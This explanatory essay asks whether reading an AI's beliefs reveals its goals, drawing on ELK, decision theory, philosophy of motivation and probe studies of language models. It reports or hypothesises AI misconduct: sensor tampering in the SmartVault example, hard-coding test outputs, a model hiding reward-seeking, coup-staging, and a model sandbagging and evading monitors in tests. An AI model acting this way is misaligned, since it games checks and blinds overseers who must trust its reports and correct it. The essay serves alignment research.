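# Why knowing what an AI believes does not settle what it will do

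## What does the objection say, and which proposals is it aimed at?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them intend, and to keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Several research proposals approach this problem by trying to find out what a system believes. If developers could do this reliably, they could ask an AI whether a plan is dangerous, reject dangerous ones, and repair the system that produced them. Critics reply that even complete success would not settle what the AI is aiming at, how it will act under pressures it has not met, or whether the people overseeing it can judge the consequences it reports.

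Researchers working on honest AI try to train systems that report what they believe. Those working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) study the case where the AI knows facts that its overseers cannot observe, so nobody can check its answers. Transparency researchers read the AI's chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts) or its activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) instead of relying on its answers. These lines of work overlap, since reading activations well enough would also reveal latent knowledge. All of them aim at belief access, which is overseers' ability to reliably find out what an AI believes, by whatever method. An overseer here is any person or institution that must approve, correct or stop the AI.

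### A diamond and a camera

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which the Alignment Research Center set out the ELK problem. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators designed to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. Humans judge whether they like the predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best. Most of these sequences are far too complicated for the owners to follow, but they can see a diamond in the footage.

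The search, though, selects plans whose predicted footage shows a diamond. A plan that swaps in a fake or interferes with the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief. (Scott Alexander, in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction for general readers, has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens.) More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system may find plans that fool all the sensors at once. They would rather use the missing information, which the predictor must already contain. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after the tampering, and it could hardly have done so without representing the tampering somewhere. So the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

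Getting an honest answer from the predictor is hard. The obvious method is to attach a second output, a "reporter", and train it on simple episodes in which humans are sure what happened. But two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers match wherever people are right, which covers all the training data if the labels are good. They differ when tampering is clever enough to fool people, which is the only case the owners were worried about. If humans mislabel some episodes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

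### Belief, honesty, truthfulness, goal

The vault story relies heavily on the word "know". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with definitions. The paper describes an AI's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what influences what. Some variables stand for chance events, some for the AI's decisions, and some for utility, the score that good decisions raise. It needs two such diagrams, one for how the world works and one for how the AI thinks it works. The AI's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from its own diagram once it has observed everything it can.

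An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model makes most probable. Write Y for the variable, o for what the AI observes and Pr_A for probability according to the AI's model. Then the answer y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honest and true answers with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he passes on their call on an occasion when they are wrong. He is honest but mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another has linesmen who never err, but he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too, but he has a false model of the world that a more capable referee would not have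 had. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer, then above some threshold of capability its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

A goal is whatever the system uses to rank outcomes when it chooses, and in this formalism it is a utility function. It has a separate node from the chance variables that describe the world, and the definition of honesty does not mention it. Friedl and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does as well as possible in training by the developers' measure but fails in some new situation. There, it is just as good at serving a different utility function, and does very badly by the developers' measure.

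These definitions simplify a good deal by assuming that the AI and its questioner share one list of variables, so neither has a concept the other lacks, and that each answer is a single best guess with no probability attached. Philosophers have no agreed theory of what it takes for a machine to believe something, and Friedl and colleagues try not to depend on one. With real systems, researchers estimate beliefs from the system's statements, its activations, or the picture of the world its choices imply, and these estimates may not match.

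### Three claims

The objection is easier to test once it is split into its parts, because different evidence bears on each.

The objection's first claim is that access to a system's beliefs does not reveal its goals. Even if the reporter in the SmartVault were a perfect direct translator, so that the owners could learn where the diamond would end up under any plan, they would not learn what the system selects plans for. This hardly matters in the SmartVault, because plans are scored outside the predictor using the owners' judgments, and the owners can mark down any plan that loses the diamond. It matters a great deal for a system that acquired its goal in training and stores it somewhere in its weights, as agents built from language models presumably do. Christiano and colleagues recognise this difference, and count it as an advantage that their questions are about the outside world rather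 than what the AI is "trying" to do. The claim would be false if beliefs and observed choices together determined a system's goals closely enough for practical purposes, or if an honest system could simply report its goals.

The claim about conduct is that knowing what an AI believes in familiar conditions does not tell overseers how it will act in unfamiliar ones. An AI might behave well in every test its developers devise, then learn that they plan to replace it or find that its instructions conflict with a goal it has acquired. It might also believe that one action is best and take another. Showing that readings of an AI's beliefs in familiar conditions predict its conduct in unfamiliar ones would refute the claim.

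The last claim is that overseers may not be able to judge what an AI honestly tells them. Anyone can act on a report that the diamond is gone, but a forecast of what a redesigned financial system would do over thirty years could be entirely accurate and its readers might still not know whether they should want that system. A defender can reply that overseers need to understand very little, as long as they get honest answers to a few simple questions about whether people are safe and the cameras are working.

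Refuting one claim would not refute the others. An AI with known and decent goals could still make forecasts that nobody can assess, and overseers with excellent judgement could still be surprised by an AI that acts differently under threat.

### Who makes the objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an early version of the objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he replies to imagined defenders of truthful AI, ELK and interpretability (the branch of transparency research that studies a network's internals). He warns that he is probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. Much of what he writes does not assume that developers can tell what an AI believes, since he expects a sudden jump in capabilities to break both the honesty training and the tools for reading beliefs. He makes the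 objection itself in smaller remarks. He tells the defender of truthful AI that even if developers built an AI that went on telling the truth, they would still have to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. His main reply to the defender of ELK is that the elicitor will not keep pace with the AI, but he adds that developers who did catch bad behaviour might have no quick way to train it out.

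His reply on interpretability is the most relevant of the three here. He says interpretability would solve the hard problems only if the tools kept working for difficult concepts in a very capable AI, if that AI happened to have an architecture that people can aim at a concept of their choosing, and if the tools gave people enough understanding to do the aiming. Only the first condition is about reading the AI; the other two are about steering it, which restates his claim about goals.

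Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more directly in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* (2025), an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that many people in the industry, including a handful of laboratory leaders, have told them an AI cannot deceive us because we will be able to read its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can read it well. Even if somebody could, they argue, and an alarm rang whenever an AI noticed that its preferences and its operators' preferences diverged, developers still wouldn't know from this how to build an AI that cares about good things. They also think that retraining the AI when the alarm rings would mostly teach it to hide. They consider mind-reading helpful but not a solution.

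Neither text presents experiments. Soares says his is meant to show how he thinks, not to justify his whole background view, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a picture of advanced AI that many researchers do not share. Whether or not a reader accepts that picture, some of the three claims may hold for current systems and others may not, which is a reason to assess each one separately.

### What the proposals' authors claim

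A reduction here is a claim that solving one subproblem would solve alignment or leave only easy work. The industry view that Yudkowsky and Soares report would be a bold reduction. Advocates are more careful in print. In Alexander's description of the hope behind truthful AI, people ask the system whether an action will lead to murder and, if it says yes, try to debug and retrain it, so the truthful answer is the start of the repair. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

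Christiano and colleagues come closest to reducing alignment to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They call ELK central to alignment and a good candidate for a subproblem that contains all of the real difficulty. But they also call it much narrower than alignment, and list what it leaves out, including the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, and the meaning of "corrigibility".

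In Christiano and colleagues' plan for using a solution to ELK, the new AI's goal would come from a human's scoring of possible futures. They imagine Cakey, an AI whose developers train it to bake delicious cakes and which eventually stages a coup so that it can force people to give its cakes top marks. The developers would try to extract Cakey's knowledge without building Cakey. An honest reporter would translate that knowledge into facts, which a human with AI assistance would use to score the futures. The developers would then train a new AI on the scores. Christiano and colleagues believe that the ELK step contains much of the difficulty of this plan, though they expect many problems in the other steps too.

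They concede much of what the objection says about conduct. They write that even a perfect implementation would not eliminate the existential risk from power-seeking AI, because the final round of training could produce a system that behaves well until deployment and catastrophically afterwards. They hope the same techniques would help there, since both problems require a way to make training produce an honest policy rather than a dishonest one that scores equally well.

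*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is more optimistic than the critics about the overseers' judgement. It says there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. Narrow elicitation means getting honest answers only to questions that humans already understand and that have unambiguous answers. The hope is that people whom the AI keeps safe can work out the hard questions later. For this to work, it must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. People must also be content with AI systems that mostly wait for future humans to decide what is good. Finally, the AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what humans want and will say, and the humans in the process must be basically reasonable.

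Almost nobody, then, argues that access to an AI's beliefs is enough by itself. People disagree about how much work remains after gaining that access, and whether the remaining work is easier than gaining it.

### How far belief access has come

The critics grant belief access for the sake of argument. Nobody has it yet, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is even possible at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues have now proved that training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee success. They consider an AI that labels code as correct or faulty, and an engineer who rewards the labels she agrees with. If she never errs on the training examples, "give the right label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same reward every time, so a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either. The two rules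 give different labels later, on code with faults too subtle for her to see. If she does make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will end up simulating the engineer. The first result shows that training can fail, but not how likely failure is. It also does not apply to methods with another basis for favouring the honest agent, such as inspecting its internals. Mostly it formalises a worry that Christiano and colleagues had already explained with the diamond.

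Researchers have made progress in reading models' internals. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool that turns a model's activity at a given moment into a ranked list of words the model is poised to say, now or later. To build it, they measured how small changes in activity shift the model's later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lists seem to track something the model uses. In one experiment, which Anthropic describes in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, Claude named rugby. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model other researchers had trained to pander to known biases in its reward system and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared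 among its top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to count. Without that knowledge, an overseer who saw "reward" on the list could not tell whether the model was seeking reward or just representing the concept, because the tool lists concepts without showing how they relate. It also covers only concepts that are a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense. Anthropic estimates that the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on another model.

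Chains of thought are much easier to read, but in at least one leading model they have become less informative. OpenAI stated on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating material in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes the company's safety card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise better aligned than Sol. It reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That improvement is harder to interpret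 because the number of flags depends on how well the monitoring works, and Astra reveals less. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry more about what follows Astra. They fear that its reported architecture, the looped Transformer, will become normal across the industry, and that other companies will extend it until people cannot read AI models' reasoning at all.

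## Why do beliefs alone not determine what an agent does?

The critics' claim about goals has a simple counterpart in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × U(s)

Here s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome s if it takes action a, and U(s) is the agent's utility for that outcome. Overseers with perfect access to the agent's beliefs would know every P in this sum, but they would still need the U's to tell which action has the highest expected utility.

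### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose a coding agent has to deal with a bug, and its developers will run a set of tests on the result. The agent can try to fix the bug properly. It thinks this has a 0.6 probability of removing the bug and passing the tests, and that otherwise the bug will stay and the tests will fail. Or it can find out what outputs the tests expect and write them directly into the program, which is called hard-coding. It thinks the tests would then pass with probability 0.95, but the bug would certainly remain.

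Suppose the agent values passing the tests at w and fixing the bug at 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. A successful fix achieves both, for a total value of 1, so trying to fix the bug is worth 0.6 whatever w is. Hard-coding is worth 0.95w. The two options are equal when w = 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. An agent with w = 0.5 values hard-coding at 0.475 and tries to fix the bug, while an agent with w = 0.8 values it at 0.76 and hard-codes.

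If questioned, both agents would honestly report that hard-coding leaves the bug in place, that the tests would very probably pass anyway, and that a proper fix fails four times in ten. Work on eliciting latent knowledge is meant to bring out facts like these, but overseers cannot use them to tell the agents apart. Overseers who ask whether the bug is gone can still turn down hard-coded work, though they have to ask each time because they do not know which agent they are dealing with.

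Beliefs settle the choice in some cases. The threshold for w is the chance that the fix works divided by the chance that hard-coding passes the tests. If the developers wrote tests that hard-coding would pass only half the time, the threshold would rise to 1.2, and even an agent that cared only about passing would fix the bug. When one option is better by every goal the agent might have, overseers can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goal. Developers can sometimes arrange this, but they have to anticipate the tempting option before the agent thinks of it.

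### Working back from choices to goals

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for using access to an agent's beliefs to find its goals. If overseers know the agent's probabilities and see it hard-code, they can conclude that w is at least 0.63. Suppose they then give it an easier bug, which it thinks it can fix with probability 0.8, while its estimate for hard-coding stays at 0.95. The threshold is now 0.84, so if the agent fixes this bug, w must lie between 0.63 and 0.84. A third task, with a 0.7 chance of a successful fix, would cut that range roughly in half, and with enough well-chosen tasks the overseers could measure w as precisely as they liked.

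Developers could conclude much less without knowing an agent's beliefs. An agent with w = 0.3 cares mainly about the bug, but it will still hard-code if it thinks a fix has only a 0.2 chance of working, because 0.95 × 0.3 is 0.285, which is more than 0.2. That agent needs a better estimate of its own abilities, whereas the agent with w = 0.8 needs a different goal. Both agents hard-code on this task, but developers who could read their probabilities would know which repair to attempt.

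Decision theorists have long known that choices can in principle reveal beliefs and utilities together. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a modern account of Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", describes his problem as separating what an agent's beliefs and desires each contribute to its choices. Ramsey began with a proposition the agent has no stake in, such as whether a coin lands heads. A person who prefers a holiday to a book might be offered either the holiday on heads and the book on tails, or the reverse. If she doesn't mind which, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Any prize she likes as much as either bet must then lie halfway between the book and the holiday in utility. Repeating this gives a scale of utilities, and the bets she accepts on other matters then reveal her other probabilities. The method depends on finding propositions the agent has no stake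 in, and *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (2017) offers a theorem meant to avoid this requirement.

Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit. To make the probabilities unique, he had to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever else is true of the world. Otherwise an observer could not tell a person who thinks a market crash unlikely from one who thinks it likely but would have little use for money after it. Both would refuse a bet that pays out in a crash, because only the product of probability and utility affects expected utility. If the observer could read the probabilities directly, Savage's assumption would no longer be needed to tell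 the two people apart.

So knowing an agent's beliefs does help to identify its goals, and by more than critics usually allow. One limit is that choices reveal preferences only about outcomes that differed between the options. The bug example allows for just two things the agent might care about. If the agent also wanted to keep its access to the company's servers, its choices would not reveal this until some harder task put that access at stake.

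### What if the agent does not choose well?

Ramsey and Savage assumed that the agent's preferences are consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the agent's rationality, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about machines that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to humans watching machines.

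An agent can be described as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the environment perfectly, and knows what the agent would do in every situation, cannot rule out any reward function. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

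The whole record of the agent with w = 0.8 therefore fits an expected-utility maximiser that cares a lot about passing tests. It equally fits an agent that dislikes passed tests and fixed bugs, in the same proportions, and always picks the option it expects to be worst for itself. It also fits an agent that wants nothing and acts purely by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, absurd as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Reversing both halves of an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so the agent that wants the opposite and chooses the worst is about as simple as the sensible one. The reflex agent is simpler still, or nearly so, because any explanation has to generate the behaviour and this one adds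 almost nothing else. This holds for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and offer it as a conjecture. For a human, it would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

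A wrong guess about the reward function could lead to a large loss. One theorem implies that, whatever a machine does without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the reasons people fail to act rationally, alongside forgetfulness and limited planning. Knowing what a person believes would let us account for the false beliefs. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that holds gin mixed with petrol. Someone who saw only the drinking might conclude that he likes petrol or that he chooses very badly, but someone who also knew what he believed about the glass would conclude neither.

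The rest of the problem remains. The agent that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst has exactly the same probabilities as the sensible agent, so reading them cannot rule it out. Nobody seriously suspects a coding agent of that, but milder versions of the difficulty are realistic. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Write β for how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. For the bug example this gives

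odds of hard-coding over fixing = exp(β × (0.95w − 0.6)).

Suppose the agent hard-codes in 70% of a large number of identical tasks. If the overseers assume that β is 10, their estimate of w is about 0.72. With a β of 4, which means the agent is more erratic, the estimate is about 0.85. With a β of −10, which means the agent tends towards the worse option, it is about 0.54. The agent's beliefs and record are the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because the overseers make different assumptions about its competence.

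A second task with different probabilities would give a second equation, and the two would together determine β and w. But this works only if the agent's mistakes are noise of this kind. Human mistakes are often systematic, and anyone who treats them as noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Overseers could misread an agent in the same way if it had picked up a habit of hard-coding whenever it saw a test file. They would conclude that it strongly wanted to pass tests, when it might have no stable preference about passing them.

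People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and they often agree with each other. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what an agent wants. For AI systems, the natural assumption is that an agent that plans well when developers know its objective also plans well when they don't. This seems reasonable for capable systems, but it is an assumption about how the agent plans, and reading the agent's beliefs about the world could not confirm it.

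### The rule for combining beliefs and goals

An agent could surprise its overseers even if they know its beliefs and goals, because it still has to combine the two into a decision. Smith discusses someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy it. There may be nothing wrong with his beliefs or with how he draws conclusions from them, but he fails to form the further desire that his belief and existing desire should lead to. Researchers have measured similar failures in language models.

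Agents that make no such mistake can still follow different rules. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The formula at the start of this section favours taking only the opaque box, which is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for both. That formula belongs to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it indicates about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so causal decision theory favours taking both, which always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone.

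Two players could agree on every fact about this game, want money equally, and still act differently. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) report, with some scepticism, the usual view that the two theories recommend different actions only in problems of this type. On that view, the choice of rule makes no difference for most coding tasks. It could matter for an AI whose developers have run many copies of it in tests, since what it does now would be evidence of what the copies did and of what the developers expect.

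### Can a belief supply the goal?

So far the agent's beliefs have not restricted w. Philosophers call this picture Humean, after David Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires any particular desire. If he was right, even knowing all of an agent's beliefs would not, in principle, settle its goals. If he was wrong, some beliefs may bring a goal with them, and overseers who read those beliefs would also learn part of U. The bug example can't be used to test Hume's view because it assumes that view by letting w vary freely.

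Few dispute that ordinary factual beliefs alone do not move people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who can believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and be quite unmoved by that belief. Hume's opponents, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, base their case on moral beliefs. Some of them hold that believing it right to keep a promise moves a person directly, at least a little. Others hold that the belief produces a desire, and that the belief and desire together move the person.

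Smith (1987) gives an influential modern defence of Hume's side in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. His argument, as he restates it a year later in *Reason and Desire*, depends on whether a mental state is supposed to fit the world or the world is supposed to fit it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should give up the belief, whereas someone who wants there to be milk has a reason to go to the shop. Having a goal is a state of the second kind, so a belief cannot amount to having a goal. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, objected that Smith had missed the central issue and that his arguments would not settle it. Others have answered that moral beliefs fit the world both ways, since they describe how things are and also direct the believer to act.

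Smith concedes, however, that his argument does not exclude norms of reason that lead from beliefs to desires, and this matters more to the overseers. Perhaps rationality requires that anyone who believes she can help another person get what he wants also wants to help. Her belief would then explain why she has a motive to help, without itself being that motive. If such norms exist, we could predict some of a perfectly rational AI's goals from its beliefs, even though Smith is right about motivation. The objection therefore needs a stronger premise than Smith's, namely that an AI could have all the relevant beliefs and reason well, yet still lack decent goals.

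Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, tries to rule out one such link between belief and desire. He imagines a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend, and Meane is his opposite but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have overruled all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like the wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like the wish to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move us too. The essay *Moral Motivation*, on the blog Fake Nous, objects that the ordinary word "desire" doesn't cover the cold kind. If "desire" means whatever moves a person, then it is trivially true that only desires move people. An AI's goal, understood as whatever ranks outcomes when it chooses,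 is an equally broad notion. Every agent that chooses consistently has a goal in this sense, and overseers still want to know whether the agent's beliefs reveal what that goal is.

Lewis then takes his opponents' view in a precise form, according to which a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, and write V(A) for how desirable the agent finds A, G for the proposition that A is good, and C for the agent's probabilities. The view says that V(A) = C(G), and that this stays true whatever the agent learns. Hájek and Pettit explain the simpler of the two refutations that Lewis eventually gave, and numbers make it easy to follow. Suppose the agent's probabilities are these:

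| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A does not happen | 0.3 | 0.2 |

C(G) is 0.6, so the equation requires V(A) to be 0.6 too. New evidence then moves 0.1 of the agent's credence from the bottom right cell to the bottom left, which raises C(G) to 0.7. In decision theory, the desirability of A depends only on what the agent expects if A happens. The top row, where A happens, has not changed, so V(A) is still 0.6 and no longer equals C(G).

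This result counts against only a narrow claim. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. In the table, A's expected goodness is the probability that A is good if it happens, which is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, both before and after the evidence arrives. Broome thinks both sides should accept this version. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

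Hájek and Pettit avoid the problem in a different way, by letting the proposition G depend on the agent's state of mind, so that it can change whenever the probabilities do. Lewis thought this made it too easy to avoid the problem. It would also be of limited use to an overseer, because G may depend on what the agent already values, and the overseer would then need to know those values before knowing which belief to look for.

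Suppose Hume's opponents are right. The agent with w = 0.8 believes that hard-coding is wrong, and this belief alone counts against hard-coding by some amount m. Hard-coding was ahead by 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.16, so the agent will still do it unless m is greater than 0.16. The anti-Humean view doesn't imply that m is that large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers in this debate generally take no position on how strong moral motivation is, and they apparently all deny that it normally overrides everything else. Overseers would also have to distinguish an AI that believes hard-coding is wrong from one that merely believes people call it wrong. A system trained on human writing would almost certainly have the second belief, which is an ordinary factual one.

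The dispute between Hume and the anti-Humeans affects what overseers could hope to find by reading an AI's beliefs. Anti-Humeans treat a failure to be moved by one's moral beliefs as a failure of understanding. If they are right, an AI that hard-coded despite believing that hard-coding was wrong would misunderstand something about its situation, and a complete enough reading of its beliefs might show what. On Hume's view, an agent with w = 0.8 need not be mistaken about anything, so there may be no such defect to find.

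## Do language models act on the beliefs that can be read from them?

Several research groups have tested whether language models act on their beliefs or fail to, as Smith's art buyer does. They use puzzles and simple games in which a model has no reason to hide anything or go against its instructions, so bad intent is not a plausible explanation if it acts against what it seems to believe.

### Working out the right move and making another

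Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a version of the bandit problem. The model sees a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around an average that the model does not know. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to divide them between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it knows little about. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus is larger the less often the button has been pressed. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

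The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly identified the top-scoring button in 87% of its calculations, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It more often (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction) pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, even though it had calculated a higher score for an untried one.

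This gap is visible without interpreting activations, because the model writes out the calculation just before it acts. However, the problem may be narrower than the model being unable to act on what it knows. When the researchers made Gemma2 27B try every button before choosing freely, it came close to matching the algorithm, so it seems to have trouble specifically with choosing an unfamiliar option.

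*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker mismatch in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model had to cross a maze drawn in text characters, collecting a key and unlocking a door on the way to a goal. The researchers examined three decisions in which it chose to walk into a wall. They showed it the same maze again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning, and asked whether that direction was blocked. In all three cases it correctly answered yes.

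The researchers picked these three cases because they were failures, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The researchers also asked their questions in a separate run, so the model may have noticed the wall only because they asked about it. To find out what the model believed while it was deciding, they examined its activations.

### Measuring the gap

Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 trips through the maze, with a total of 3,194 decisions. At each step the model was given the full map but not its earlier moves, reasoned, and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers estimated its beliefs with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. One probe predicted the model's position, another whether it had the key, and a third whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible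 states of the game.

To estimate what the model valued, the researchers worked backwards from its moves. They assumed that it was noisily rational, and looked for the values that made its recorded moves most likely. They then asked how much value each move lost compared with the best move available. Write q(s) for the probability that the probes give to state s, T(s, a) for the state that action a leads to from s, and g for the value of a state. If the model takes action a, the expected loss splits into two parts:

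R = max_a′ Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a))

I = Σ_s q(s) max_a′ g(T(s, a′)) − max_a′ Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a′))

R is the belief-action gap, the value lost because the agent does not take the action that its own beliefs and preferences favour. I is the value of perfect state information, what the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing. In Okcu and colleagues' made-up example, the agent might be in any of nine positions. It goes right, which is worth 2.47 on average across the nine. Going up would have been worth 3.95, so R is 1.48. If the agent could find out where it was before choosing, it would average 5.34, so I is 1.39, the only part of the loss that better information would remove.

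The researchers calculated both quantities twice, once when they made the model answer immediately and once after it had reasoned.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| R as a share of the total | 69% | 46% |

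After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In states absent from the probes' training data, the position probe was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The rise in I probably reflects the probes' loss of precision more than real uncertainty in the model, which had access to the map throughout.

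The size of R is also hard to trust. After reasoning, the inferred values predict 45.2% of the model's moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent failure to act on beliefs must therefore come from errors in the inferred values. Before reasoning, the values predict 29.2% of moves, so R may fall after reasoning partly because the values fit the later moves better. The method can also mistake a habitual error for a preference, which would make R too low.

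Still, one control suggests that the gap is real. In a separate maze with four rooms, the researchers used the same activations to fit one value function to the model's moves and another of the same kind to the best possible moves. The first predicted the model's moves 45.4% of the time, and the second predicted the best moves 96.0% of the time. The activations evidently contained enough information to tell good moves from bad ones, but the model often chose bad moves anyway.

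In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) wrote the payoffs into the prompt so that they would not have to infer the model's values. They tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model must estimate from past rounds. In one of the payoff tables, A earns the model 3.7 points if the opponent plays A and 9.1 if the opponent plays B, while B earns 8.5 and 4.2 respectively. A model that thinks the opponent plays A 70% of the time should expect 5.32 points from A and 7.21 from B, so it should play B.

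The researchers used a probe to read the model's estimate of its opponent, then compared the model's play with the best reply to that estimate. Over 1,000 games, the best reply would have earned more than the model's play in about 95%. For Llama, the best reply to the decoded estimate would have captured 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Llama's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play.

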